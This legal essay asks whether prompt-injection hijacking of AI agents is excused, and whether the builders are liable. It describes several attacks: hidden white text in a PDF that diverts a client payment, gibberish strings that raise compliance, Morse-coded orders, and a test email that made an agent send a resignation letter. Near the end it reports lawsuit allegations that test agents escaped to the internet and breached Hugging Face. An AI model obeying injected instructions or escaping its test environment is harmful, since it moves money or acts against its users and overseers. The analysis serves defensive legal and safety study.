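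Much of this resembles the law firm. The attacker hid the text, nobody at the firm consented to it, and without it the agent would have paid the right account. The Australian wording fits particularly well because it depends on causation, which is easier to prove for software than for people. Nobody could put Kingston back in the same room sober and see what he did. An investigator can restore the inbox, delete the white text and run the same model again. Outputs vary, so one rerun would prove little, but fifty correct payments without the text and fifty wrong ones with it would be better evidence than any pharmacologist could give about a drink. (This assumes that the vendor still has the same version of the model and that the firm kept its logs.)

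Intoxication is a poor comparison because drugs disturb a person's capacities generally, while the white text left the agent's capacities alone. The agent could have paid the day's other clients correctly before and after it robbed this one. The text also specified which account number to use, which a drug can't do. The Model Penal Code defines intoxication as a disturbance of capacities caused by introducing "substances into the body". A lawyer might stretch "substances" to cover text, but would find it much harder to show a disturbance in an agent that read the text accurately and carried it out efficiently.

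The agent more closely resembles Kingston himself, but that comparison weakens the excuse. On his account, the drug released a desire that he normally controlled. Prompt injection also exploits an existing disposition, the readiness to follow instructions that customers pay for. Kingston was convicted under English law because he formed the intent, whatever had released it. If choosing an account and ordering a payment to it counts as intending the payment, the agent formed an intent too.

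Some attacks are more like drugs. Researchers have used automated searches to find strings of characters that look like gibberish to a person but make a model much more likely to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The string interferes with the model's processing without giving it a reason to comply or making any claim that could be true or false. The attacker usually still has to add an ordinary sentence saying what to do.

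### Threats and false emergencies

Duress is a better model than intoxication in one respect, because a person under duress can still think clearly. In *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984), a taxi driver from Bogotá swallowed balloons of cocaine and flew with them to Los Angeles. He said traffickers had threatened to kill his wife and small child. He knew what he was carrying, followed a plan and behaved sensibly, and the federal appeals court still held that a jury should hear his duress defence. A hijacked agent's competence therefore doesn't count against duress, though it does count against some other excuses.

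The duress defence in section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*) requires that the defendant acted because somebody used or threatened unlawful force against "his person or the person of another", and that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation" could not have resisted it. The English defence, which the House of Lords restated in *R v Hasan* (2005), is narrower. It requires a threat of death or serious injury to the defendant, the defendant's close family or somebody for whose safety the defendant would reasonably feel responsible. The defendant must have genuinely and reasonably believed in the threat and could not reasonably have taken evasive action, and the defence is never available for murder. Both systems can also deny the defence to people who carelessly got themselves into the situation.

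The white text in the PDF fails the first requirement of duress because it contains no threat. A threat has to reach the person it is meant to influence. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #67*, a proposed duress law for the US capital, covers every kind of message, but only if another person received and understood it. Most prompt injections contain no threat for an agent to understand.

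An attacker could easily write an injection that contains a threat. Suppose the white text had said that kidnappers would kill a hostage unless the money arrived by noon. The agent has no body to threaten, but the Model Penal Code's duress defence also covers threats to other people. It would be hard to say whether the agent felt anything like fear, but the case can be decided without knowing. A bookkeeper who found such a message in a stranger's email would show it to a colleague or call the police, and would have no duress defence if they paid without telling anyone. The agent could likewise have asked the employee. In England, having that option would defeat the defence. The defence would also fail under the D.C. draft, which requires a reasonable belief that the crime was necessary to prevent the harm.

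Attackers can also invent an emergency that involves no threat from anyone. Hidden text might tell an agent that a firm's client files are leaking and that it must delete them immediately. The nearest rule is the "choice of evils" defence in section 3.02 of the Code, which covers people who break the law because they believe it necessary to avoid a greater harm. Those who judge the need recklessly or negligently lose the defence for offences that require only recklessness or negligence. But the emergency in this example is a case of deception, because the agent would face no hard choice without the false statement.

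### Acting without control

Lord Denning gave the classic definition of automatism in *Bratty v Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (1961). An act is involuntary if the muscles move "without any control by the mind", as in a convulsion, or if the person is unaware of doing it, as in sleepwalking. Courts are reluctant to apply this definition, as the facts of the case show. George Bratty had strangled a young woman and said that a kind of blackness had come over him, which his lawyers blamed on a form of epilepsy. The jury rejected insanity, and the House of Lords refused to let him rely on automatism instead, because the only evidence that he had lost control was the evidence of mental disease. Lord Denning added that an act isn't involuntary merely because the person could not resist the impulse to do it.

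A later English case, *Attorney General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, applied an even stricter test. A lorry driver had steered along the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a parked van, killing two people. An expert testified that long hours on a monotonous road can put a driver into a trance-like state called "driving without awareness". The jury acquitted the driver, but the Court of Appeal held that the jury should not have been allowed to consider automatism, because the defence requires a total destruction of voluntary control and a driver who is still steering retains some.

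Hijacked agents keep a great deal of control. The law firm's agent had to find the payment tool, fill in the amount correctly and submit a request that the bank would accept. In the Grok theft, the model decoded Morse code before passing on the order. If a lorry driver who kept to the hard shoulder with only dim awareness had too much control for automatism, so did these agents.

Complex behavior doesn't necessarily rule out automatism, though, at least in the United States. The commentary on §704-400 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes describes a line of cases in which courts acquitted people for "unconscious, but highly animated, action" during epileptic episodes, after head injuries or while sleepwalking. The line goes back to *Fain v. Commonwealth* (1879), in which a man asleep in a Kentucky hotel shot the porter who was trying to wake him. Those cases depended on whether the person was conscious,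 and an unconscious person can do complicated things.

Automatism is even harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody knows how to show that an agent was conscious during its ordinary payments and lost consciousness for the fraudulent one. If software is never conscious, everything an agent does is automatism, including the hundreds of payments it gets right, and the doctrine can't distinguish the hijacking from them. Literal automatism would require somebody else to operate the agent's tools while the model played no part. The Cline release came close to this, because the intruder published it with a stolen credential, but the agent did nothing at that stage that needed an excuse.

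### Following a hypnotist's words

Hypnosis looks like a more promising model. Section 2.01(2) of the Model Penal Code lists conduct "resulting from hypnotic suggestion" as involuntary, alongside reflexes and sleep, and some states have adopted this, including Hawaii in *HRS §702-201*. A hypnotist uses words, as an attacker does, and the subject can do complicated things in response. Some English textbook writers think that hypnotised people can understand instructions and carry them out but have no deliberative control, a description that fits a hijacked agent well.

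The law here may rest on a mistake about hypnosis. Hoctor (2009), in *The Influence of Hypnosis on Criminal Liability*, traces the rule to the drafters' view that a hypnotised person is too dependent and helpless to be criminally liable. The drafters relied heavily on psychoanalytic writing from the 1940s to the 1960s. Psychologists have since divided into "state" theorists, who think hypnosis puts people into an altered condition in which their actions are involuntary, and "non-state" theorists, who think subjects act voluntarily, responding to expectations and playing a part more or less knowingly. According to Hoctor, most modern opinion rejects the idea that hypnosis can force people to commit crimes they would otherwise refuse to commit. US courts had accepted the defence in principle, but none had upheld it by the time Hoctor wrote. Critics also object that the Code gives a complete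 defence without any inquiry into how badly hypnosis affected the particular defendant.

On the state theory, hypnosis excuses people because it takes them out of their normal condition. A hijacked agent never leaves its normal condition, because it follows hidden text in a PDF the same way it follows its user, by continuing a string of tokens. The non-state theory, on which a hypnotised person is responding to cues about what somebody wants, describes the agent better, but it gives the hypnotised person no excuse.

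The modern view is that hypnotised people won't carry out suggestions they find repugnant. Models also refuse many injected instructions, particularly openly harmful ones. A good attacker gets round this by making the act look harmless. The white text, for example, contained no instruction to steal. Hoctor reports the argument that an ordinary person would not kill on a hypnotist's orders but might do something terrible if convinced that a stranger was endangering their child. Similarly, subjects who think they are taking part in a safe experiment may do things that are really dangerous. In both examples the person acts on a false belief, which can be an excuse even without hypnosis.

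### The defrauded clerk

Suppose the law firm had employed a human bookkeeper, and the thief had sent a convincing letter on the client's notepaper giving new bank details. If the bookkeeper paid the new account, that would not be theft by the bookkeeper, who thought the money was going to its owner. This explanation doesn't rely on intoxication, duress or automatism.

Section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code makes a mistake of fact a defence when it "negatives" the state of mind that the offence requires. Strictly, this is a failure of proof, not an excuse. Kingston intended to do what the law forbids and argued that he should not be blamed for that intention, whereas the bookkeeper never intended to deprive the client of anything. A court can therefore accept *Kingston* in full and still acquit the bookkeeper.

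An agent can be wrong about a fact, such as whose account number it has, or about authority, meaning whose orders it should carry out. The law firm's agent made both errors. Bankrbot obeyed an order sent from Grok's own account, and its error was almost entirely about authority. A bank clerk who receives a properly signed instruction is in much the same position, and few people would call that clerk careless, let alone dishonest.

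The comparison fits less well when there were warning signs, as in Howard's quiz experiment. A clerk who sees that a letter looks wrong and pays anyway has a weaker claim to have been deceived. More generally, developers label the output of tools, so an agent reading a PDF has information that the text came from a document, not its user. It is unclear whether such an agent was mistaken about anything or had the right information and failed to use it.

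An experiment could help to show whether the agent was deceived about who sent an instruction or simply obeys any instruction it reads. The experimenter would keep the hidden sentence the same and change what the agent is told about its origin. If the agent pays when the sentence seems to come from the client but refuses when a clear label says "unknown sender", it distinguishes between sources and the attacker deceived it about this one. If it pays either way, it was treating any sentence in the imperative as an order, which is a defect in the product rather than grounds for a legal defence.

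Another difference is that the human bookkeeper could not have fallen for the white text, because the attacker wrote it for the agent alone. This makes the agent's error more understandable, but it also means that imagining a careful person in front of the same screen is not enough to judge whether the error was reasonable.

An honest mistake is not always an excuse. It defeats a charge that requires purpose or knowledge, however foolish the mistake was. Where negligence is enough for the offence, the mistake helps only if it was not itself negligent, and the Code counts only a "gross deviation" from reasonable care as negligence. Under section 2.04(2), people whose conduct would have been a different crime if the facts had been as they supposed can still be guilty at the level of that other crime. Suppose hidden text persuaded a human bookkeeper to hide client money from the tax authorities,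 and the account turned out to belong to a thief. The bookkeeper could not plead innocence merely because they had meant only to help evade tax. Similarly, an agent has a poor excuse if an attacker persuades it to do something plainly improper, even if the details it was given are false.

Despite these limits, the defrauded clerk is the best general model for a hijacked agent. It explains how an agent can plan, adapt and use its tools skilfully while doing something that nobody who set it to work wanted. It also treats the attacker's lie as central to what happened.

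### Responding to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have an influential account of why drugs, spasms and threats excuse people, which concerns moral rather than legal responsibility. As Lagioia and Sartor summarise it, people are responsible for what they do when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that produced the decision must be the person's own, and it must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances the person would have recognised a strong reason not to act and refrained because of it. Powerful drugs, direct manipulation of the brain and coercive threats all excuse because they bypass the person's decision-making or leave it too unresponsive to reasons.

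Whether an agent responds to reasons is unusually easy to test in software. A tester can keep the model and the white text the same and change the surrounding facts, for example by adding a note to the client's file that she never changes her bank details by email, raising the payment to $10 million, or putting the new account in a name on a fraud list. If the agent stops in most of these variations, the process that made the payment responds to reasons and happened to miss one. If it pays every time, it wasn't responding to reasons on this kind of decision, and the drug and the trance become better comparisons.

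But the result depends on what counts as the process. Described broadly, the process is the model handling its inbox, and it responds to reasons, since it deals sensibly with most of what arrives. Described narrowly, it is the model reading this attacker's text, and it may not respond to reasons, since it might send the money whatever else the file contained. Philosophers have long raised this problem for Fischer and Ravizza's theory of human responsibility, and it applies to software too. The broad description seems fairer for judging whether the agent is fit for its job, which is dealing with untrusted text, while the narrow one is more natural for judging what the attacker did.

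Ownership is harder still to establish. Fischer and Ravizza think that people come to own the way they make decisions by seeing themselves as answerable for what it produces. People normally do this as they grow up. They have not done it for a desire that a neuroscientist secretly implanted yesterday, so that desire would not count as their own. One company trained the law firm's model and another gave it tools, and there is no clear sense in which the agent ever took responsibility for the way of deciding that resulted. If it never did, it fails the ownership condition whether it pays the right client or the thief, and the theory gives a hijacked agent no special excuse. The theory does give a reason to look at the people who made the process and chose to use it.

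The defrauded clerk fits the theory differently from the others. The clerk's control is intact, because the clerk responds to reasons, but the reasons given were false. Fischer and Ravizza treat knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility, so the excuses have no single thing in common. Automatism and severe intoxication are failures of control, mistake is a failure of knowledge, and duress leaves both largely intact but makes the right choice too great a sacrifice to demand. The law doesn't always follow the philosophy. In *Kingston*, the defendant was not acquitted even though a drug had weakened his control.

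### Which model for which attack

The label "prompt injection" covers attacks that work in quite different ways, so no one model will suit all of them.

| What the injected text does | Closest model | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| States a false fact, such as a new account number | Mistake of fact | The agent may have had the correct details on file |
| Poses as an order from the user or another authorised source | Mistake about authority | Labels may have shown where the text came from |
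| Threatens harm to somebody unless the agent complies | Duress | The agent could usually have asked a person for help |
| Invents an emergency | Choice of evils, resting on a mistake | The agent may have had time to check |
| Gives a stranger's order that the agent follows without being misled about its source | Hypnotic suggestion | Hypnosis may not excuse people, and the agent is in its normal state |
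| Uses meaningless strings to make compliance more likely | Involuntary intoxication | The agent's other abilities remain intact |

Real attacks often combine several of these. The law firm's white text contained a false fact and an order, and an attacker could have added a deadline and a line of gibberish. The table includes automatism only in the special form of hypnosis, because an attack that left the model with no control would have to bypass the model entirely.

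For human defendants, excuses are meant to prevent undeserved punishment. The law firm's agent faces no punishment, but the choice of model can guide its repair. Lagioia and Sartor argue that a system that causes harm intentionally or recklessly has a different kind of fault from one that causes it innocently, and needs a different response. If the system had a harmful aim, its makers can try to remove the aim without reducing its powers. If it did harm innocently, they have to restrict what it can do or improve its understanding of its situation. On the clerk model, training the law firm's agent to be more honest would achieve nothing, because dishonesty wasn't the problem. Requiring a person to approve changed bank details would have saved the $100,000.

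The choice of model also affects what a court can attribute to the people behind the agent. If the law treats the agent's conduct as the firm's, as Gervais and Nay's approach would allow, then under the clerk model the firm paid the wrong person by mistake. It would be strange for a prosecutor to charge the firm with theft for that mistake. The firm would still owe the client her money, just as it would if a human bookkeeper had honestly paid a forger, even though the bookkeeper would have committed no crime.

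## The view that builders must answer because hijacking is foreseeable

On this view, the model developer and the agent vendor must answer for a hijacking because they knew that hidden text could hijack an agent and still sold agents that can make payments. They are like an agency that sends a bookkeeper to handle client money despite knowing that its staff sometimes obey letters from strangers. If the bookkeeper honestly pays a forger, the view holds the agency responsible, even though the bookkeeper may deserve no blame.

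The argument is mainly about civil liability for negligence (failure to take reasonable care), but it has a moral counterpart. People who foresee a harm, could easily prevent it and go ahead anyway deserve some blame for it, even if someone else intends it.

In the United States, a negligence claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that foreseeability can matter at each of these stages. The question each time is roughly whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of this kind.

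### What the builders knew

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose rankings of software flaws many programmers use as a checklist, put prompt injection first in its 2023 list of risks for applications built on language models, and again in the 2025 edition. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, with "agent goal hijack" at the top. A vendor that began selling payment agents in 2026 could not plausibly claim that hijacking was unforeseeable.

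OpenAI made the best-known admission the same month, when writing about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledged that an agent that does more for its users is also a "higher-value target". It also said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", a line quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. OpenAI compared the problem to scams and expected to reduce the risk over time by finding and fixing attacks faster.

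OpenAI had also watched the attack work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the company built an automated attacker that planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. The agent, which was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply, read the email while going through the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained Atlas against attacks of this kind. The law firm attack differed only in what the hidden text asked for.

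The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams. People can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can repair its model, so the comparison shifts responsibility towards users. The objection is fair about the model itself, but businesses don't rely only on alert staff to stop scams. They also require a second signature or a phone call before sending money, and an agent vendor can build the same step into its product.

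These admissions show that OpenAI knew in general terms that some attacks would succeed against some customers. Cline's position was worse because a researcher had reported a particular flaw in its set-up before the intrusion, which makes doing nothing much harder to defend. A claimant suing a small vendor would probably have neither an admission nor a specific warning to cite, and would have to rely on sources like the OWASP lists to show what a reasonable vendor would have known.

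### A duty to strangers

The law firm's client never bought anything from the agent vendor, which would once have defeated the claim. But in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court allowed a driver who had bought his car from a dealer to sue the manufacturer over a defective wheel. The court reasoned that the manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would injure whoever drove the car.

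A second obstacle is that US law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from criminals, so a passer-by has no legal duty to stop a mugging. The vendor's position is different because it supplied the agent the thief used. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Hackers had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. The court held that the employer owed its employees a duty of care because the way it collected and stored their data had created the risk, and that the hackers' crime did not remove that duty.

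States differ on how much foreseeability matters in deciding whether a developer owes a duty. Abungu reports that Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that question altogether, while most states still consider it. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there are strong policy reasons against one. New York courts look closely at the facts, so a developer can argue early that nobody could have predicted the particular accident and, if the judge agrees, keep the case from reaching a jury.

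Abungu wants to relax that test by having courts treat any personal injury from the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of an autonomous agent as foreseeable when deciding whether its developer owed a duty. The developer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care or that the injury was too remote from anything it did wrong. Abungu argues that developers should not escape liability by pointing to their models' unpredictability, because they chose it. They could have used simpler methods, such as decision trees or systems of fixed rules, but preferred models that were more accurate but harder to understand.

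This argument overstates how much choice developers had. A decision tree can't read a stranger's email and work out which payment is due, so for many tasks developers could build only an unpredictable agent or none at all. The argument is stronger for decisions made after the model exists. The law firm's vendor could have used the same model and made the agent ask for approval before paying a new account.

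Abungu's reform also matters less for prompt injection than for other failures, because the builders predicted prompt injection in print. The reform would help most when a familiar attack causes harm in an unusual way. In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. If hidden text in a referral letter caused the error, a New York judge might ask whether the developer could have foreseen that a letter would change the surgery schedule. Under Abungu's test, the family would only have to show that misuse or malfunction of the agent caused a personal injury.

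### When the only loss is money

Abungu deliberately leaves out purely financial losses, the only kind the law firm's client has suffered. Most US states ordinarily bar negligence claims for such losses, even when they were foreseeable, because they can spread almost without limit and courts expect businesses to divide these risks by contract.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A huge gas leak had driven thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses lost customers. The loss was easy to foresee, but the businesses could not recover it in negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

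Courts disagree about whether a hacked company is liable for other people's financial losses. In 2018 a federal appeals court, applying Illinois and Missouri law, refused to let banks recover their fraud losses from Schnuck, a grocery chain, after thieves stole its customers' card details. *Dittman*, however, allowed the employees' claim for financial losses. The client might cite *Dittman*, but it is a better precedent against the firm, which took charge of her money, than against the vendor, which sold the firm a tool.

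England also generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant has assumed responsibility towards the claimant. A vendor that has never heard of the client is unlikely to have done so. In either country, the client can more easily demand her money from the firm. The firm can then try to recover from the vendor under their contract, where the vendor's terms may matter more than whether it could foresee the hijacking.

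Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes two changes to US negligence law that could help a claimant sue the builders directly. The first would extend the developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. The second, a "malfunction doctrine", would let the claimant go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance.

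The first change is hard to apply to hijacking. From the outside, sending $100,000 of a client's money to a thief looks like serious wrongdoing, but if the agent was more like a defrauded clerk, the closest human analogy is an honest mistake. The second change fits more easily, since customers can legitimately expect a payment agent not to follow instructions in a PDF. It would not be enough alone, because a malfunction helps to prove breach, and a client to whom the builder owed no duty would lose before the court considered breach. To help victims of financial hijackings, courts would have to focus on what the agent did and ignore how innocently it acted.

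### What reasonable care would have cost

If the client establishes that the builder owed her a duty, she must then show that it took less care than it should have. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*. If a precaution would stop only some accidents, the test should compare its burden with the part of the expected loss it would prevent.

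Nobody has published reliable figures for agents like the law firm's, so the following numbers are assumptions:

- The firm makes 2,000 client payments a year, and 40 of them go to an account that differs from the one on file.
- Checking a payment takes five minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, or $5.
- It costs the vendor $500,000 to build an automatic pause for changed account details. Spread over 1,000 customers and five years, this is $100 per firm per year.
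- The pause would stop nine in ten attacks.
- Without it, a firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $1,000.
- The agent saves the firm $40,000 a year in staff time.

| Precaution | Yearly cost per firm | Expected loss prevented | Required by the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks changed account details | $300 | $900 | Yes |
| A person approves every payment | $10,000 | At most $1,000 | No |
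| The vendor doesn't sell the agent | $40,000 | $1,000 | No |

On these numbers, the vendor was careless to leave out the pause but not to sell the agent, and it did not have to bring back the chore that the firm bought the agent to avoid. This result is fairly robust, because the pause would be worth its cost as long as more than about one firm in 300 suffered such a theft each year. If the rate were one in 10,000, the pause would prevent only $9 of expected loss, and leaving it out would not be careless under the formula.

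This calculation also answers a common defence. A builder may say that since nobody can fully solve prompt injection, nobody can be negligent for failing to solve it. But negligence law has never required perfect safety. It asks about particular precautions, and a pause can be worth building even if one attack in ten gets through. The same reasoning protects careful builders. A vendor that took every worthwhile precaution was not negligent merely because an attack succeeded. (How well the technical defences work is a separate question, and the answer could change the numbers a lot.)

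A vendor also cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors leave out the pause too. As Abungu notes, US courts have long held that a whole industry's usual practice can be careless.

One objection to the formula is that some of the benefits of a riskier agent go to the vendor and the firm, while the client bears part of the risk without having chosen it. Gregory Keating, a tort scholar whom Abungu cites, thinks the law should demand more than efficient precautions against physical injury, because such injuries damage people's ability to run their own lives. His argument is less persuasive when the only loss is money, which a payment can fully replace. US juries rarely hear the formula, because judges usually ask them what a reasonable person would have done.

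A 2003 settlement shows how regulators treated SQL injection, an earlier attack of the same type. In February 2002, a visitor used it to read customers' credit card numbers through the website of Guess, a clothing company. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that such attacks were well known in the industry and that simple, publicly available measures could have prevented them. Guess agreed to set up a security programme and have outside experts assess it regularly.

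*Guess* shows that an attacker's crime does not necessarily protect a company that left a well-known security flaw unfixed, but it offers limited support for liability over prompt injection. The case was a settlement and decided no point of law, and the FTC charged Guess with deceiving customers by promising to protect their data, not with negligence. A more important difference is that programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, while no equivalent fix exists for language models. Guess's failure is more comparable to omitting simple safeguards around the model, such as requiring a check before the agent pays a new account.

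### A crime that was the expected danger

Causation has two parts. The first, factual causation, is whether the loss would have happened without the carelessness. If the agent had paused, the employee would probably have called the client and discovered the fraud. The vendor could reply that a busy employee might have clicked "approve" without looking. Logs of how employees at other firms handled earlier pauses would help to show how likely that was.

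The second part, which US lawyers call proximate cause, limits liability for remote consequences. The builder's most natural defence here is that a thief stole the money, since a deliberate crime by a third party is a standard example of a superseding cause. Section 448 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, treats such a crime as superseding if the defendant merely created an opportunity for it. It makes an exception if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that someone might take the opportunity.

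Section 449 goes further. If the likelihood of a third party's act is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent", that act does not cut off liability, even if it is a crime. If a warehouse hires a guard who goes home early and thieves empty the building, the guard's employer cannot escape liability by calling the theft unexpected, because the guard's job was to keep thieves out. Similarly, the pause for changed account details is mainly there to stop fraud, so calling the fraud unexpected does not excuse leaving the pause out.

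The leading modern example is *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), in which Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss claims against airlines, airport security companies and Boeing. People injured on the ground and the families of the dead alleged that careless screening had let the hijackers board. The airlines argued that they owed no duty to people on the ground and could not have foreseen the attacks. But hijackings had happened many times, and a crash that kills people on the ground is a foreseeable result of one, even though nobody had flown a hijacked airliner into a skyscraper before.

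The claims against Boeing alleged that its cockpit doors were too easy to force, and Boeing blamed the hijackers' crime. Judge Hellerstein held that a crash after intruders took over the cockpit was "the very risk that Boeing should reasonably have foreseen". An agent vendor is in a similar position if it puts no barrier between a stranger's text and a tool that can move money.

The judge ruled before any trial and so had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. Most of the claims ended in settlements, and no jury decided whether the defendants had been careless. Much more than $100,000 was also at stake. The claims involved deaths, injuries and physical destruction, so the bar on purely financial loss was not the main issue.

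Other courts have been more sympathetic to manufacturers. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued companies that had made the fertiliser ingredients in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), holding that the bombing was not reasonably foreseeable and was a superseding cause. The bombers had turned raw materials that worked as intended into something else. A hijacker can succeed without altering the agent, because the agent fails at part of what it is meant to do, which is to process untrusted documents without obeying them. The cockpit door is therefore the better comparison, although a model developer several steps removed from the payment tool could argue that it resembles the fertiliser maker.

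US law doesn't usually require a builder to have foreseen the details of an attack. Abungu cites a Connecticut case in which the test was whether the harm was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A builder could object that it knew prompt injection happens but not that white text in a closing statement would divert this client's money. That objection doesn't help much, because theft by hidden instruction is exactly what people fear from a payment agent.

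The objection is stronger as a point about blame. Every car manufacturer knows that some of its cars will kill people, and this alone does not make it negligent or wicked. A builder who knew that some attack would succeed had to think about precautions, but that knowledge does not establish which ones it should have taken. Foreseeability therefore helps the client most when she can also name a precaution that the builder could easily have taken but did not.

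### Whether liability would chill useful agents

A company facing lawsuits for every successful attack might sell fewer agents, or none to small customers who need them most. The Hand formula includes the benefits lost when an agent isn't sold, which is why it did not require the vendor to withdraw the product. But courts are less exact than the formula. A jury that knows a theft happened may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand, and a vendor that can't predict the verdict may take wasteful precautions or leave the market.

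Abungu replies that the proposed reform covers only personal injury and still lets careful developers defend themselves before a jury. This is a fair answer for that proposal, but a weaker one if victims could also claim financial losses, since a single successful attack could hit thousands of customers in an afternoon. Legislatures can deal with extreme cases, as Congress did after the September 11 attacks. Eleven days after the attacks, it capped the airlines' liability at the limits of their insurance, and it soon extended similar protection to aircraft manufacturers. It also set up a public fund for victims.

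Ramakrishnan argues that fear of liability discourages AI developers from looking for dangers in their own models, though society relies heavily on them to discover and report those dangers. OpenAI's resignation-letter test, for example, was useful security research, but a claimant's lawyer would want to show it to a jury. A company that ran no such test could still be liable, because courts consider what it should have known as well as what it did know, and prompt injection is a publicly listed risk. But there would be no internal test results to use as evidence against it. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate risks before release.

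### Defective products in Europe

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer may also be liable however careful it was. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

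A US claimant who alleges a design defect often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The Directive has no separate test for design. It treats a product as defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, how it interacts with other products and whether it meets safety-related cybersecurity requirements. An agent that obeys hidden text could fail this test because of its basic design, even if every copy works as the vendor intended. People are not entitled to expect perfect safety, but a vendor cannot make a defective product safe just by adding a warning.

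The agent vendor could be a defendant as the manufacturer of the finished product. The model is a component of that product, so its developer can also be liable if the model itself is defective and caused the damage.

Two of the Directive's rules are particularly important for hijacking. First, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The Directive's preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer of a defective product therefore cannot use the attacker's crime as a defence against the victim's claim. Second, a manufacturer cannot escape liability for a defect that existed because it failed to supply security updates within its control.

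Manufacturers normally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although the Directive lets member states restrict this defence. It would rarely work for prompt injection because, as OpenAI's December 2025 admission shows, the defect is already well known, and the defence doesn't cover a known defect just because nobody can fully repair it. A builder would do better to argue that the public doesn't yet expect agents to resist every attack, so an agent with good but imperfect protection isn't defective.

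The law firm and its client would still get nothing from the Directive. It compensates individuals, not companies, for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover property or data used only for professional purposes, purely financial losses such as money sent to the wrong account, or breaches of privacy alone. The Directive would help a family if their hijacked home assistant deleted their photographs or started a fire by turning on the oven, but they would have to rely on other law if it emptied their bank account.

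The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties before anyone is hurt. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. It mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, which describes prompt injection well. The rule was due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

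An agent that pays a law firm's clients probably isn't high-risk under these definitions, so Article 15 would not apply to it. Where Article 15 does apply, a breach could strengthen a later claim, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A patient injured by a hijacked medical system could invoke this presumption by showing that the manufacturer failed to comply with Article 15.

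### The Hugging Face lawsuits

Foreseeability is already at issue in two lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Both concern the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though no outsider had hijacked the agents that carried it out.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first suit on 29 September. LASST mainly claims that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law. It also relies on AB 316, a state law that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the alleged warning signs. OpenAI was testing a model's hacking abilities without the filters it uses in its public products. By 26 May agents had found a way out to the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator control of an internal software tool. OpenAI took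 the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on 16 November. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that his office calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

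If these allegations are true, the company knew that these agents had already escaped from this test environment, which is much more specific knowledge than OpenAI's general statement about prompt injection shows. A hijacking case with equally good evidence would resemble Cline's, where someone had reported the actual flaw, more than the law firm's.

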